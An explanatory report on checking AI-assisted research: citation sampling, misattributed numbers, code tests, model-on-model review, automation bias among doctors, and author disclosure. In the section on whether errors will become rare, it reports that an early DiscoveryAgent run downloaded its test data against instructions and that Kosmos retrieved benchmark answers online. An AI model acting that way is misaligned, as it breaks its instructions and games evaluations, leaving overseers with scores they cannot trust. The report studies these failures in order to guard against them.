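The European Commission stresses cross-validation in automated data analysis, and Rochester asks researchers to verify that results are reproducible. Rerunning an analysis catches numbers that the AI made up and results that depend on chance, but it can't show that the analysis was appropriate. For example, if a researcher asked a chatbot for one statistical test after another until something was significant, rerunning the final test would give the same result.

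For this reason, Auslander wants researchers to choose the test themselves before they analyse the data. She would let a model explain methods and suggest approaches, but not produce p-values, confidence intervals or other quantitative results.

A number can also be genuine but describe the wrong thing. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) examined papers from a benchmark in which nine AI agents each attempted fifteen open research problems. Only 21 of the 135 papers had passed the benchmark's integrity check by an AI judge. The team labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers by hand and checked them against the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. For example, a paper might report 91% accuracy for one method when the agent had recorded that figure for another.

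Automatically searching the files for the reported value accepted 87–95% of the misattributed numbers in this sample. Alfaqeeh and colleagues instead built a checker that uses the words around a number to work out which result it describes, then tests whether that result matches better than nearby decoy values. It certified 85 claims, and human annotators agreed with 78 of them. However, it certified only about a quarter of the claims it evaluated, and most of the rest were also traceable. A lack of certification is therefore not evidence of fabrication, but a person needs to check the number.

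The sample covers one benchmark of agents working alone, so the four-in-five figure may not apply to people who supervise their tools. The advice to ask which run produced a number applies more widely. *Beyond the Text* (2026) goes further, with a system that matches a paper's claims to its code and then tries to reproduce the results. Neither method shows that the experiment was well designed.

### Code

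Rochester asks researchers to make sure that people can read AI-generated code and that the code does what it is meant to do. Running without errors is weak evidence that it does. Suppose the Oxford researcher's script calculates the average change in patients' blood pressure but silently drops everyone who missed the final appointment. It will run and print a believable average, but only for the patients who stayed in the study.

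She could catch this by running the script on a small invented dataset that includes a patient with missing data, after working out the right answer by hand. Auslander recommends such tests, along with comparison with a reference implementation, meaning a program that people already trust. Auslander also wants researchers to verify every line and check the units, scaling and treatment of outliers. Tests miss cases nobody thought to include. If the AI also writes the tests, it may build the same misunderstanding into the script and the tests, so that a script that drops those patients would pass. Auslander encourages AI-written tests, but only if a person reviews them as carefully as the code.

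Auslander says researchers should be able to develop the underlying solution without AI before they use AI-generated code for it. Mirończuk requires less, only that they can evaluate the result. Someone can validate code they couldn't have written by comparing it with a reference implementation, which supports Mirończuk's view, but they will find it harder to think of inputs on which the two programs might differ. Auslander's line-by-line reading is realistic for a short script but much less so for the thousands of lines an agent can write in an afternoon.

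### Images

Auslander rules out generative AI for creating or altering primary data and publication-ready figures. Scripts that anyone can inspect should draw the figures from the raw data, though AI may help to write or debug those scripts. Part of her concern is that a prompt to make a trend clearer by removing outliers changes the evidence in a way readers can't see.

The UK Research Integrity Office is more permissive about images and video, but says authors must verify all the content. It suggests using Google Lens to check whether an image exists elsewhere. A reverse image search finds copies, so it will usually miss a newly generated picture of an experiment that never took place. Regenerating a graph from its data is a better way to check it. For an explanatory diagram, someone who knows the subject has to compare each part with a reliable source, because a wrongly drawn molecule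 can look as professional as a correct one.

### Proofs

Nee and colleagues put proof construction in their high-risk tier, which calls for full records, deliberate attempts to show the result is wrong, and a check by an independent method or expert. For a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, this means following every step and trying special cases with known answers. The main danger is a step that looks so routine that neither the author nor the reviewer works it out.

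A proof checker such as Lean removes most of that danger, but somebody still has to compare the formal theorem and its definitions with those in the paper. This usually takes far less time than reading the whole proof.

Computational physics needs further checks, since correct equations may not describe the physical system. Nee and colleagues divide validation into four layers. Formal checks cover equations, units and code syntax. Numerical checks establish, for example, whether a simulation settles on one answer as its grid becomes finer. Physical checks compare the result with conservation laws and observations, and what they call epistemic checks cover novelty, negative results and competing explanations. They judge automation strongest at the formal layer and often useful at the numerical one, while the other two still depend on expert judgment.

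### How many items should someone check?

Suppose a paper has 80 references, four of which are fabricated, and an editor checks 20 at random. The first fake escapes if it is among the 60 references that the editor doesn't check, which has a probability of 60/80. If it escapes, 59 unchecked places remain among the other 79 references, so the next fake escapes with probability 59/79, and so on. The probability that all four escape is

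(60 × 59 × 58 × 57) / (80 × 79 × 78 × 77) ≈ 0.31.

The editor would therefore see a clean sample about 31% of the time. Checking 40 references reduces this to about 6%.

In practice, the editor doesn't know how many fakes there are, and wants to know what error rates a clean sample rules out. By the rule of three, if *n* random checks find no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean checks in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% gives a *p* of roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any higher error rate would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time.

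The rule assumes that the sample is a small part of a large collection. When someone checks a quarter or half of a short list, fewer unchecked items could contain errors, so an exact calculation gives a lower limit than the rule does.

| References checked, out of 80 | Chance of missing all four fakes | Rule-of-three limit after a clean sample | Exact limit for this list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58% | 30% | 19 fakes (24%) |
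| 20 | 31% | 15% | 9 fakes (11%) |
| 40 | 6% | 7.5% | 4 fakes (5%) |
| 60 | 0.3% | 5% | 2 fakes (2.5%) |

These figures hold only if the editor picks the sample at random and spots every fake in it. An editor who checks the references they recognise will mostly look at real ones, and people sometimes miss fakes.

As in the example, real papers often have a few fake references among many genuine ones. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 111 million references in papers from 2020 to August 2025. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points. The audit looked for nonexistent titles, so it would have missed citations of real papers that don't support the claim.

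Sampling is therefore a poor way to look for fabricated references, especially as software can look up all 80 in minutes. It is better suited to slow checks, such as whether each source supports its sentence. A sensible plan would be to check every citation that the main conclusion depends on and a random sample of the rest, then check all the remaining citations if the sample contains an error.

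### Paying for verification

If opening a source and finding the right passage takes ten minutes, checking the 80 citations in a literature review takes more than 13 hours, while an agent may have written the review in less than an hour. *From Fluent to Verifiable* argues that autonomous systems have practical value only if verifying their work takes much less effort than generating it. For a researcher, the relevant comparison is with doing the work by hand, and 13 hours of checking still saves time if the review would otherwise have taken three weeks.

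Researchers can fail to check AI outputs properly if they don't set aside time for it. Nee and colleagues propose that funding applications and project plans include a verification budget as well as staff and computing budgets. It could pay for replication, independent code review, converting proofs into machine-checkable form, or an expert to read the figures and source data. They argue that if each researcher produces *k* times as many plausible manuscripts and the number of reviewers stays the same, the checking available per manuscript falls to roughly 1/*k* of what it was. They call the checking that authors leave to readers "credibility debt". For example, leaving a derivation unchecked may save its author minutes but take readers hours.

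The proposal is still an outline. Nee and colleagues don't suggest what share of a budget should go to verification, and they report no trial of the idea. One way to set the amount is to compare the time a check takes with the expected loss from the error it would catch. If a script has a 2% chance of containing a serious mistake, five hours of testing that reliably found it would be worthwhile whenever the mistake would take more than 250 hours to fix. The probability will usually be a guess, but a guess is enough to show why a script that sets drug doses deserves more testing than one that sets chart colours.

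The European Commission similarly asks users to adapt its guidelines with proportionality in mind, but it provides no scale. Nee and colleagues provide one based on the kind of task. In their scale, grammar and formatting need only a human reader, literature searches and code completion need source checks and software tests, and model selection and decisions to exclude data need an independent method or expert. Sorting by task is convenient but can mislead. For example, they class code completion as moderate risk, although the completed line may calculate a dose. It would be safer to start from what depends on the output and use the task only as a rough guide.

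### Can a second AI model do the checking?

A cheaper option is to have one model check another. If two models each miss 20% of errors, only 4% of errors will get past both when their misses are independent, but 20% will when they miss exactly the same errors.

Evidence from multiple-choice tests suggests that models often make the same errors. Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If each had picked at random among three wrong options, they would have agreed about a third of the time. Errors were more correlated between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and between more accurate models. The two best models available may therefore be less independent than they seem.

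*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewing more directly, using 30 items (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) with 150 planted errors. According to Song's records, Claude Opus 4.6 had generated all of this material. Claude did not review its own work significantly better in a fresh session than in the original conversation. Two fresh reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by a different model together found 56.7%.

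The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than from using different models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small and cheap model, did no better than Claude reviewing itself. The study is a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and Song excluded one set of Claude reviews because he couldn't confirm where the findings had come from. The best-known pairing in the study missed more than two-fifths of the errors.

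A model may approve wrong answers because it is lenient with all answers, or because it misses its own mistakes in particular. *Verification Mirage* (2026), on AI answers to questions about medical images, distinguishes the two by having every model judge the wrong answers of all the models and seeing whether each accepts its own more readily. A user can give a lenient checker stricter instructions, but needs a different kind of check if the checker shares the errors of the model that wrote the answer.

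When a model does the checking, the wording of the prompt affects how many errors it catches. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), models asked in general terms to check a chain of reasoning detected 31% of missing steps. When the prompt listed the types of error, they detected 79%. With both prompts, they wrongly flagged 20% of sound chains. With a prompt aimed at omissions, they detected 90% of missing steps but wrongly flagged half of the sound chains.

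Agreement between models is more informative about whether a reference exists than about whether a multiple-choice answer is right. In Naser's audit, a work that at least three models cited was real 95.6% of the time. A test question has only a few wrong answers, so models easily pick the same one, but three models will rarely invent the same paper. Agreement on a reference still doesn't show that the paper supports the claim, because the models may all have learned the same popular misreading of it.

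Nee and colleagues count a check by a different model family as independent verification, along with a check by a different method, a proof checker or a human expert. The evidence doesn't support treating these as equivalent. A database record, a proof checker and a test with a known answer don't depend on another model's judgment, though each can check only some of what needs checking. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that a language model given the same files as their rule-based checker recognised more of the correctly reported numbers, but also accepted about three times as many misattributed ones. They recommend using both.

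They also regraded 30 of the benchmark's papers with a different AI judge. Both judges ranked the companies whose agents had written the papers in the same order, but the new judge passed twice as many papers as the official one. Using a model to compare systems may therefore be more reliable than using one to decide whether a piece of work is good enough. The same problem with pass/fail judgments arises when models grade safety evaluations.

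## How well do people catch AI errors?

AI checkers miss many errors, so most rules leave the final check to a person. This relies on the person noticing the errors. Researchers can test whether people do so by planting errors in a document and counting how many of the errors they find. In the best-known experiment, which predates generative AI, journal reviewers found about three in ten of the major errors. In more recent trials, doctors did worse when a language model's advice contained errors, even after training in how to evaluate it.

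### Reviewers without AI

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, enrolled 607 reviewers from the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. The researchers inserted nine major and five minor methodological errors into each of three published reports of randomised trials. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. On average, they found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29–33%.

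The error reviewers found most often was biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had spotted this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject one.

Editors get some protection from using several reviewers. If three reviewers each had an independent 30% chance of finding an error, at least one would find it about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). The real figure is probably lower, because some errors are easier to see than others and reviewers tend to find the same ones.

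A researcher who checks her own AI tool's work can open the data and rerun the code, which these reviewers couldn't do. She also has more reason to want the result to be right. So the *BMJ* figures are only a rough guide to how well she would catch errors.

### Papers written by AI

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) reports a test closer to her situation. The team's system, also called DiscoveryAgent, carries out research projects and saves a record of each step. The team generated a paper from one of these projects, on predicting how mutations affect proteins, and inserted errors that misrepresented the code or the logs. Eight people then had an hour each to find the errors. Four had the paper and the code, and the other four also had the saved records and an AI "audit agent" that answers questions about those records.

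The four people with only the paper and code reported 21 problems in total, one of which matched a planted error. The four with the audit agent reported 33, 14 of which matched. People without the agent therefore found an average of 0.25 planted errors each, compared with 3.50 for those with it. The other reported problems weren't necessarily false alarms, since an AI-written paper may also contain errors that nobody planted.

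With four people in each group, the size of the difference is very uncertain. The developers were also testing their own product. They gave the second group more records as well as an AI helper, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

Another of their tests suggests that access to the records matters a great deal. The team corrupted 25 of 50 claims from a research project and gave all 50 to an AI auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol. They scored it on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of corrupted claims it caught with the share of its flags that were correct. It scored 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's records and 0.268 with only the report. In a similar test on another system's work, a report gave 58.7% for a figure that was actually 44.3%. A reader could notice this only by finding the original number, and even with the records, only three of six auditors noticed the error.

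### Wrong advice from a model

People may also scrutinise an output too little because a machine produced it, a tendency called automation bias. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, planned a randomised trial to measure it in doctors who use ChatGPT. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o alongside the usual medical resources. Half the doctors received recommendations without errors, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

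*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors given error-free AI advice scored 84.9% on average for diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. Using the AI was optional, but about 70% of participants in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician.

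Both groups received sound advice on three of the six patients. If they did equally well on those three, the group given flawed advice scored about 28 points lower on each of the others. No group worked without AI, and the comparison group was given correct answers, so some of the gap may reflect missing help rather than misleading advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did measure accuracy without AI. Wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below that baseline, which suggests that bad advice is worse than no advice.

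Experience gives people some protection against AI errors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had simulated the product. They made the first ten suggestions correct to establish its credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

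The people who benefit most from AI may therefore be the least able to tell when it is wrong. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the improvement. Researchers are in a similar position when they use AI outside their own field. The Oxford clinician has more to gain from a model's statistical advice than a statistician does, but she is less likely to notice if the model recommends the wrong test.

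These trials measured quick clinical judgments, with about twelve minutes per patient in the ChatGPT trial. A researcher may have weeks to check an analysis, but the extra time helps only if she uses some of it for checking.

### Does using AI weaken the ability to check it?

Checking code requires knowing how it works, and people may learn less of this when AI writes the code for them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn a Python library called Trio with or without an AI assistant. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and could write a complete, correct solution on request. All the developers had used Python for more than a year, and none had used Trio. They had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks, then took a quiz on the concepts involved, without AI.

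Developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, which ran the fellowship programme that the work was part of. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. The effect is fairly large either way, at 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.01). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but this could easily have been chance (p = 0.39).

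The gap was widest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can work out why code fails. Shen and Tamkin think the developers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them alone. The breakdown by question type was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result.

How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns:

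| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
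| Repeatedly had it debug or verify their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The people who relied on the AI to check their code learned the least. But the groups were tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so those who were struggling may have asked for more debugging help.

These results are a problem for rules that rely on the user's own competence. Auslander would let researchers use AI-generated code only for problems they could solve without it. An experienced programmer can meet that condition with skills learned before these tools existed, but a doctoral student who has used AI since the first week may never have learned them, and a rule requiring the student to check the output doesn't teach them. Supervisors may need to have students write some code by hand first, or question them about code the AI wrote.

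The study doesn't show how large this problem is in practice. It tested understanding within minutes of a short task, and no one had to find errors in AI output. Shen and Tamkin suspect that coding agents would reduce learning more than the chat assistant in the study did, because users of agents spend less time thinking about what to ask.

### What researchers say they check

Software engineering researchers should be better than most at checking AI output, since many of them study how to test software. *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering Research Landscape* (Trinkenreich, Calefato and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 457 of them between June and September 2025. About three-quarters used generative AI for research. Of these users, 34% expressed confidence in the tools, but only 9% felt safe relying on them for research tasks. They trusted AI most for writing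 and dissemination (77%), much less for analysis and interpretation (41%), and least for forming research questions (23%).

The survey also asked people who were worried about the risks how they would reduce them. Of the 138 who suggested something, 65.2% gave an answer the team classed as keeping a human in the loop, and 9.4% proposed technical safeguards. Many answers were general, such as having a person inspect everything. A few described specific checks, such as comparing the output with ordinary search results, making sure citations point to clear passages in the cited paper, or confirming that a rewritten sentence still means the same thing.

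These answers mix habits with recommendations because the question was about what people would do. The survey didn't measure how often anyone carried out the checks or how many errors they caught. People can also use AI differently from how they say they do. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did in the second, despite a stricter warning. Those participants were paid crowd workers, so the rates may not apply to academics. Still, a statement in a paper that "the authors reviewed all AI output" is weak evidence of how many errors they would have noticed.

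### What improves detection?

Oxford expects researchers to do training, and the European Commission tells them to keep learning, but the evidence that short courses help is weak. The *BMJ* trial compared two kinds of training, face-to-face and self-taught, with no training. Both trained groups found more major errors soon afterwards, but the benefit had disappeared six months later, according to a summary by ASAPbio, a non-profit that promotes open peer review. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis, pooled four trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect of training on the quality of their reports, though the trials' results differed and the estimate was imprecise. The doctors in the ChatGPT trial had 20 hours of AI training, and flawed advice still lowered their scores. That trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training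 helped.

A more promising approach is for researchers to form their own answer before looking at the AI's, so that they have something independent to compare it with. None of the trials above tested this, but the radiologists who got only a fifth of the mammograms right after a wrong suggestion would presumably have done better if they had committed to a rating first. One respondent to the software engineering survey had a student label a dataset, then had ChatGPT label it too, and comparing the two sets of labels revealed cases they had overlooked. Researchers can't do this for a whole literature review, but before running an AI-written script they can write down the rough size and direction of the effect they expect.

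Blind re-analysis applies the same idea with a second person, who gets the data and the question but not the first result. It takes more work than reading the paper but can uncover problems that reading doesn't. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study in which researchers requested the data and code for 204 papers in *Science* and could reproduce the results of only 26% of them. All 204 had passed the journal's review. That study wasn't blind, and many of the failures may have come from missing data rather than mistakes.

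A language model could make re-analysis cheaper. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) recommends automated re-analysis as a first check on whether the data support the reported findings. But the model may have seen the published paper in training, in which case the re-analysis isn't fully blind. Authors could also learn to write papers that pass the automated check without doing better research.

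Checklists help most with finding what a paper leaves out. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, trained junior researchers used an online tool based on CONSORT, the standard list of what a report of a randomised trial should contain. They detected inadequate reporting more accurately than the journals' usual review process did. Omissions seem to be hard for AI reviewers as well. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several frontier models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them deletions of information. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so the most successful systems may just have flagged more problems, real or not. A checklist also can't show that what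 a paper does report is true. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, an extra review based on reporting guidelines may improve papers slightly, but the evidence isn't conclusive.

A team can estimate how many mistakes its checks miss by planting errors and counting how many are caught. For example, a laboratory might plant ten errors in AI-written code, and a reviewer might find six of them along with twelve real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewer catches about 60% of both. The code therefore had about 20 real errors (12 ÷ 0.6), of which about eight remain. The estimate will be too optimistic if the planted errors are easier to spot, and Litvak acknowledges that nobody knows how his planted errors compare with those in real papers. Someone also has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove them afterwards.

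Warnings about particular outputs can help too. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors with AI training recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case showing the advice's likely accuracy. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other doctors (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light was based on the average rating from three other language models. It may work less well on ChatGPT's own mistakes than on planted ones, because different models often make the same errors. Asking the model to explain itself is less reliable. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes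 make people trust wrong advice more.

The main argument for limiting the volume of AI output is that people have little time to check it. In the *BMJ* training trial, reviewers spent an average of just under two hours on each paper. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites early estimates that link detected AI use to 36–60% more preprints per researcher or group, and reviewers' working hours haven't grown to match. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people also tend to defer more to a machine when its output is harder to verify. Shorter outputs and fewer submissions should therefore help, but none of these studies varied how much people had to check.

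### Will errors become too rare to look for?

A sceptic might still doubt that checking is worth the time. As models improve, people will spend more hours reading for each error they find, and at some point the harm they prevent may not justify those hours.

The objection is partly right, and falling attention makes it stronger. Psychologists who study visual search have repeatedly found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that an older model gets 100 of 1,000 outputs wrong and a checker catches 60 of them, leaving 40. A newer model gets only ten wrong, but the checker has grown used to correct answers and catches three. The user is much better off with seven remaining errors, but the same hours of checking now catch three errors instead of 60.

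The medical trials may understate how much people's attention slips when they check AI output. Half of the ChatGPT recommendations in the flawed group contained errors, which gave the doctors a fair chance to become suspicious. A researcher whose tool is wrong once in a hundred uses has much less reason to be suspicious. None of these trials varied the error rate, so it is unknown how quickly attention falls in research work.

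The value of checking also depends on how bad the remaining errors are. Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) compared a frontier model with human experts at writing code for a data analysis in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*. They measured average performance, how much the answers varied and how large the errors were, and concluded that models don't consistently match experts. Large errors can matter even when they are rare. For example, if a script calculates the right drug dose 99 times and gives ten times the correct dose once, its average accuracy is high, but a hospital would still want someone to check it.

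Recent research systems also still make serious errors. Queen and colleagues used an audit agent to trace saved records and found that an early run of DiscoveryAgent had downloaded the test data for its protein task, although they had told it not to. They restored the project to an earlier point and blocked the relevant web addresses, so that preventing another download wouldn't depend on someone noticing it. They also excluded a rival system, Kosmos, from the comparison because it had retrieved the benchmark's answers from the internet. Either error could have produced an impressive score with nothing visibly wrong in the final paper.

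## What must be disclosed, and what happens to those who break the rules?

Readers can't tell from a finished paper alone whether an agent downloaded its own test data or whether anyone tested the analysis script. Universities, funders and publishers therefore ask authors to disclose how they used AI, and they penalise some of those who misuse it. So far, few published papers contain a disclosure, and investigators usually need a visible sign of trouble before they look further.

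### Which uses should authors disclose?

*Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* gives four reasons for disclosure: it helps the scientific community assign credit, evaluate and reproduce the work, investigate problems later, and trust that the researchers met professional standards. These reasons are stronger for some uses of AI than for others. A reader of a clinical trial would want to know that an agent chose the statistical model, but not that a chatbot corrected the punctuation.

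In *Disclosing Artificial Intelligence Use in Scientific Research and Publication*, Resnik and Hosseini (2025) distinguish mandatory, optional and unnecessary disclosure. They would require disclosure only when the use of AI is both intentional and substantial. Use is intentional if the researcher directly employs the tool for a particular purpose. It isn't intentional if, for example, a search engine runs a language model in the background without the researcher asking for it.

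This would probably require the Oxford clinician to disclose her use of AI for the literature review, the analysis script and the first draft. Asking a chatbot to fix her spelling is intentional but hardly substantial, so she could choose whether to mention it. Rewriting is harder to classify, because a chatbot asked to improve her English might turn a correlation into a claim about cause, for example by changing "patients who took the drug had lower blood pressure" to "the drug lowered patients' blood pressure".

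Hosseini et al. (2025), in *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary*, reverse a position that some of them took two years earlier. They now think that the general arguments for disclosure don't hold for writing assistance, and that compulsory disclosure is unnecessary and counterproductive. In *Be transparent*, the publisher Frontiers gives nearly the opposite advice, telling researchers to disclose even minor or experimental uses. An author who doesn't know which rule a journal will apply is safer following Frontiers. But if authors declare every grammar check, readers may stop paying attention to the declarations that matter.

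Computer science conferences are no more consistent. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) examined 65 of them and found disclosure policies at 35. Of those, 29 borrow closely from the policies of four professional societies. Two of the societies, the ACL and the ACM, explain when authors need to disclose, based on how new the generated text is or whether the AI helped with research or only with writing. The other two, the AAAI and the IEEE, ask authors to disclose any use but offer little guidance on when or where. The societies have made only minor changes to these policies since early 2023, although AI agents have become far more capable.

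Oxford University Press, which belongs to the University of Oxford but sets its own rules for authors, surveyed more than 2,600 researchers worldwide and found that 74% were unclear about which AI uses they should disclose. The press updated its guidelines for authors and editors in response, according to Heaton's *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (2026). Research Information's *Oxford updates AI disclosure guidelines for academic authors* (2026) reports that book and article authors must now disclose any "significant" use and explain how the tool contributed. They also remain responsible for verifying AI-generated content, and the press advises them to take particular care with unpublished, copyrighted or sensitive material. The new wording is simpler than that of many older policies, but authors must still judge whether borderline uses, such as the rewritten sentence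 about blood pressure, are "significant".

A common disclosure standard may eventually help. A group that includes the creators of several existing disclosure schemes is consulting researchers on a global standard, with support from publishers' and ethics organisations, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure* (2026). A consultation document from the International Science Council (2026) proposes a common core that each discipline can adapt, and says the standard shouldn't be harder to follow for researchers with less institutional support. Its open questions include which uses to disclose, where in the article to disclose them, and whether authors who used no AI should have to say so.

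### What should a disclosure contain?

Frontiers offers a template in *Be transparent* that has the author name the tool and its version, the task, the research stage and the kinds of input the tool received, then state what the tool did not do and who checked its output. NIH and the US Office of Research Integrity (ORI) also want authors to describe image editing and to give enough detail in the methods for others to reproduce the work. None of the four computer science societies tells authors which details to include.

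The account of checking is the most useful part of a disclosure and the easiest to write badly. The Oxford clinician could write that she compared every citation behind the main conclusion with its source, and ran the script on an invented dataset of 12 patients, two of whom had missing readings. This would be more useful than declaring that she reviewed all AI output. It could also be untrue, but a reader or editor could ask for the dataset and rerun the test.

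*The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure* (2025), based on interviews with editors of health education journals, recommends enough detail for readers to judge how AI influenced the work and how the authors evaluated that influence. This standard is a better guide to the length of a disclosure than a word limit. Disclosing the use of AI for translation may take one sentence, while disclosing that an agent ran the whole analysis may take a page and a link to the agent's saved records.

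### How often do authors disclose?

The largest study, *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025), found disclosures in about one paper in a thousand. It examined the policies of 5,114 journals from the top quarter of a citation ranking. In January 2025, 3,556 of them required disclosure, 27 banned authors from using AI, two allowed AI without requiring disclosure, and 1,529 had no identifiable policy. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure.

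He and Bu then searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023. Only 76 disclosed AI writing assistance in the methods or acknowledgments. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. For that quarter, they estimated from the papers' wording that the share of AI content was about 40 times the disclosure rate, which would be around 17%.

This doesn't mean that 39 of every 40 authors who used AI broke a rule. The method estimates AI use across a large group of papers and can't distinguish polishing from drafting. Some journals collect disclosures in a cover letter or submission form, where a search of published papers won't find them. He and Bu also didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy, so some authors may have submitted before there was a policy to follow. Even allowing for all this, a disclosure rate below half a percent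 is very low.

Nearly all the journals with AI policies permit AI use, although He and Bu's title suggests that journals were trying to reduce it, so the similar growth of AI content in journals with and without policies is not surprising. Whether policies increase disclosure is more relevant, but the study offers only weak evidence on this because its sample overrepresents open-access publishers. About two-thirds of the papers with a disclosure appeared in journals with a policy, and 70% of all journals had one. If about 70% of all the sampled papers were also in journals with a policy, having one made little difference to disclosure.

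More recently, *Moving from disclosure to substance in AI transparency*, which draws on preprints from the biology server bioRxiv, found that disclosure rates are rising. In Oxford University Press's 2026 survey, nearly half of journal authors did not acknowledge the full extent of their AI use, according to Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘not fully disclosing’ AI use, OUP survey reveals* (2026). That is a much lower rate of non-disclosure than He and Bu found, but the two studies are hard to compare because the survey relied on researchers' own accounts, while He and Bu searched published papers, most of them at least a year older.

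Some authors knowingly conceal their AI use. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* cites a 2025 *Nature* survey of 5,000 researchers. Of the mid-career researchers, 17% said they had used AI to write a section of a paper without disclosing it, and another 47% said they had not but would be willing to.

Fear of the consequences is part of the explanation. In the Oxford University Press survey, 44% worried that disclosure would make others think less of their work. Jackson and colleagues try to reassure authors that there should be no "penalty" for using AI at the *Journal of Clinical Investigation*, and *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure* advises other journals to be more open about their own non-punitive approach. But editors can't promise that a reviewer or a hiring committee will take the same view. Only 36% of researchers in the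 survey recorded their AI use as they worked. Someone who has used several chatbots over a year without taking notes may be unable to write an accurate disclosure even if they want to.

### Why isn't disclosure enough?

Readers can learn from a disclosure how the author used AI, but the work can still be wrong or impossible to check. *Moving from disclosure to substance in AI transparency* found that papers with an AI disclosure were not reliably more likely to share their code or data, even when the disclosure named a tool and described its purpose. It recommends separate requirements for AI disclosure and for sharing code and data.

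In the Oxford University Press survey, about 80% of respondents said they always cross-checked AI outputs for reliability, and 83% had established practices for checking citations. If the figures for checking and for recording cover the same people, more than two in five respondents always check AI output but don't record their use of it. Many of them may check carefully, but they would have little to show an editor who asked.

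Disclosure rules can also put honest authors at a disadvantage. Authors who disclose that AI wrote their analysis invite questions that those who stay silent probably won't get. Journals could reduce this disadvantage by asking every author the same questions about how they tested their code, whether or not AI wrote it.

### When does AI misuse become research misconduct?

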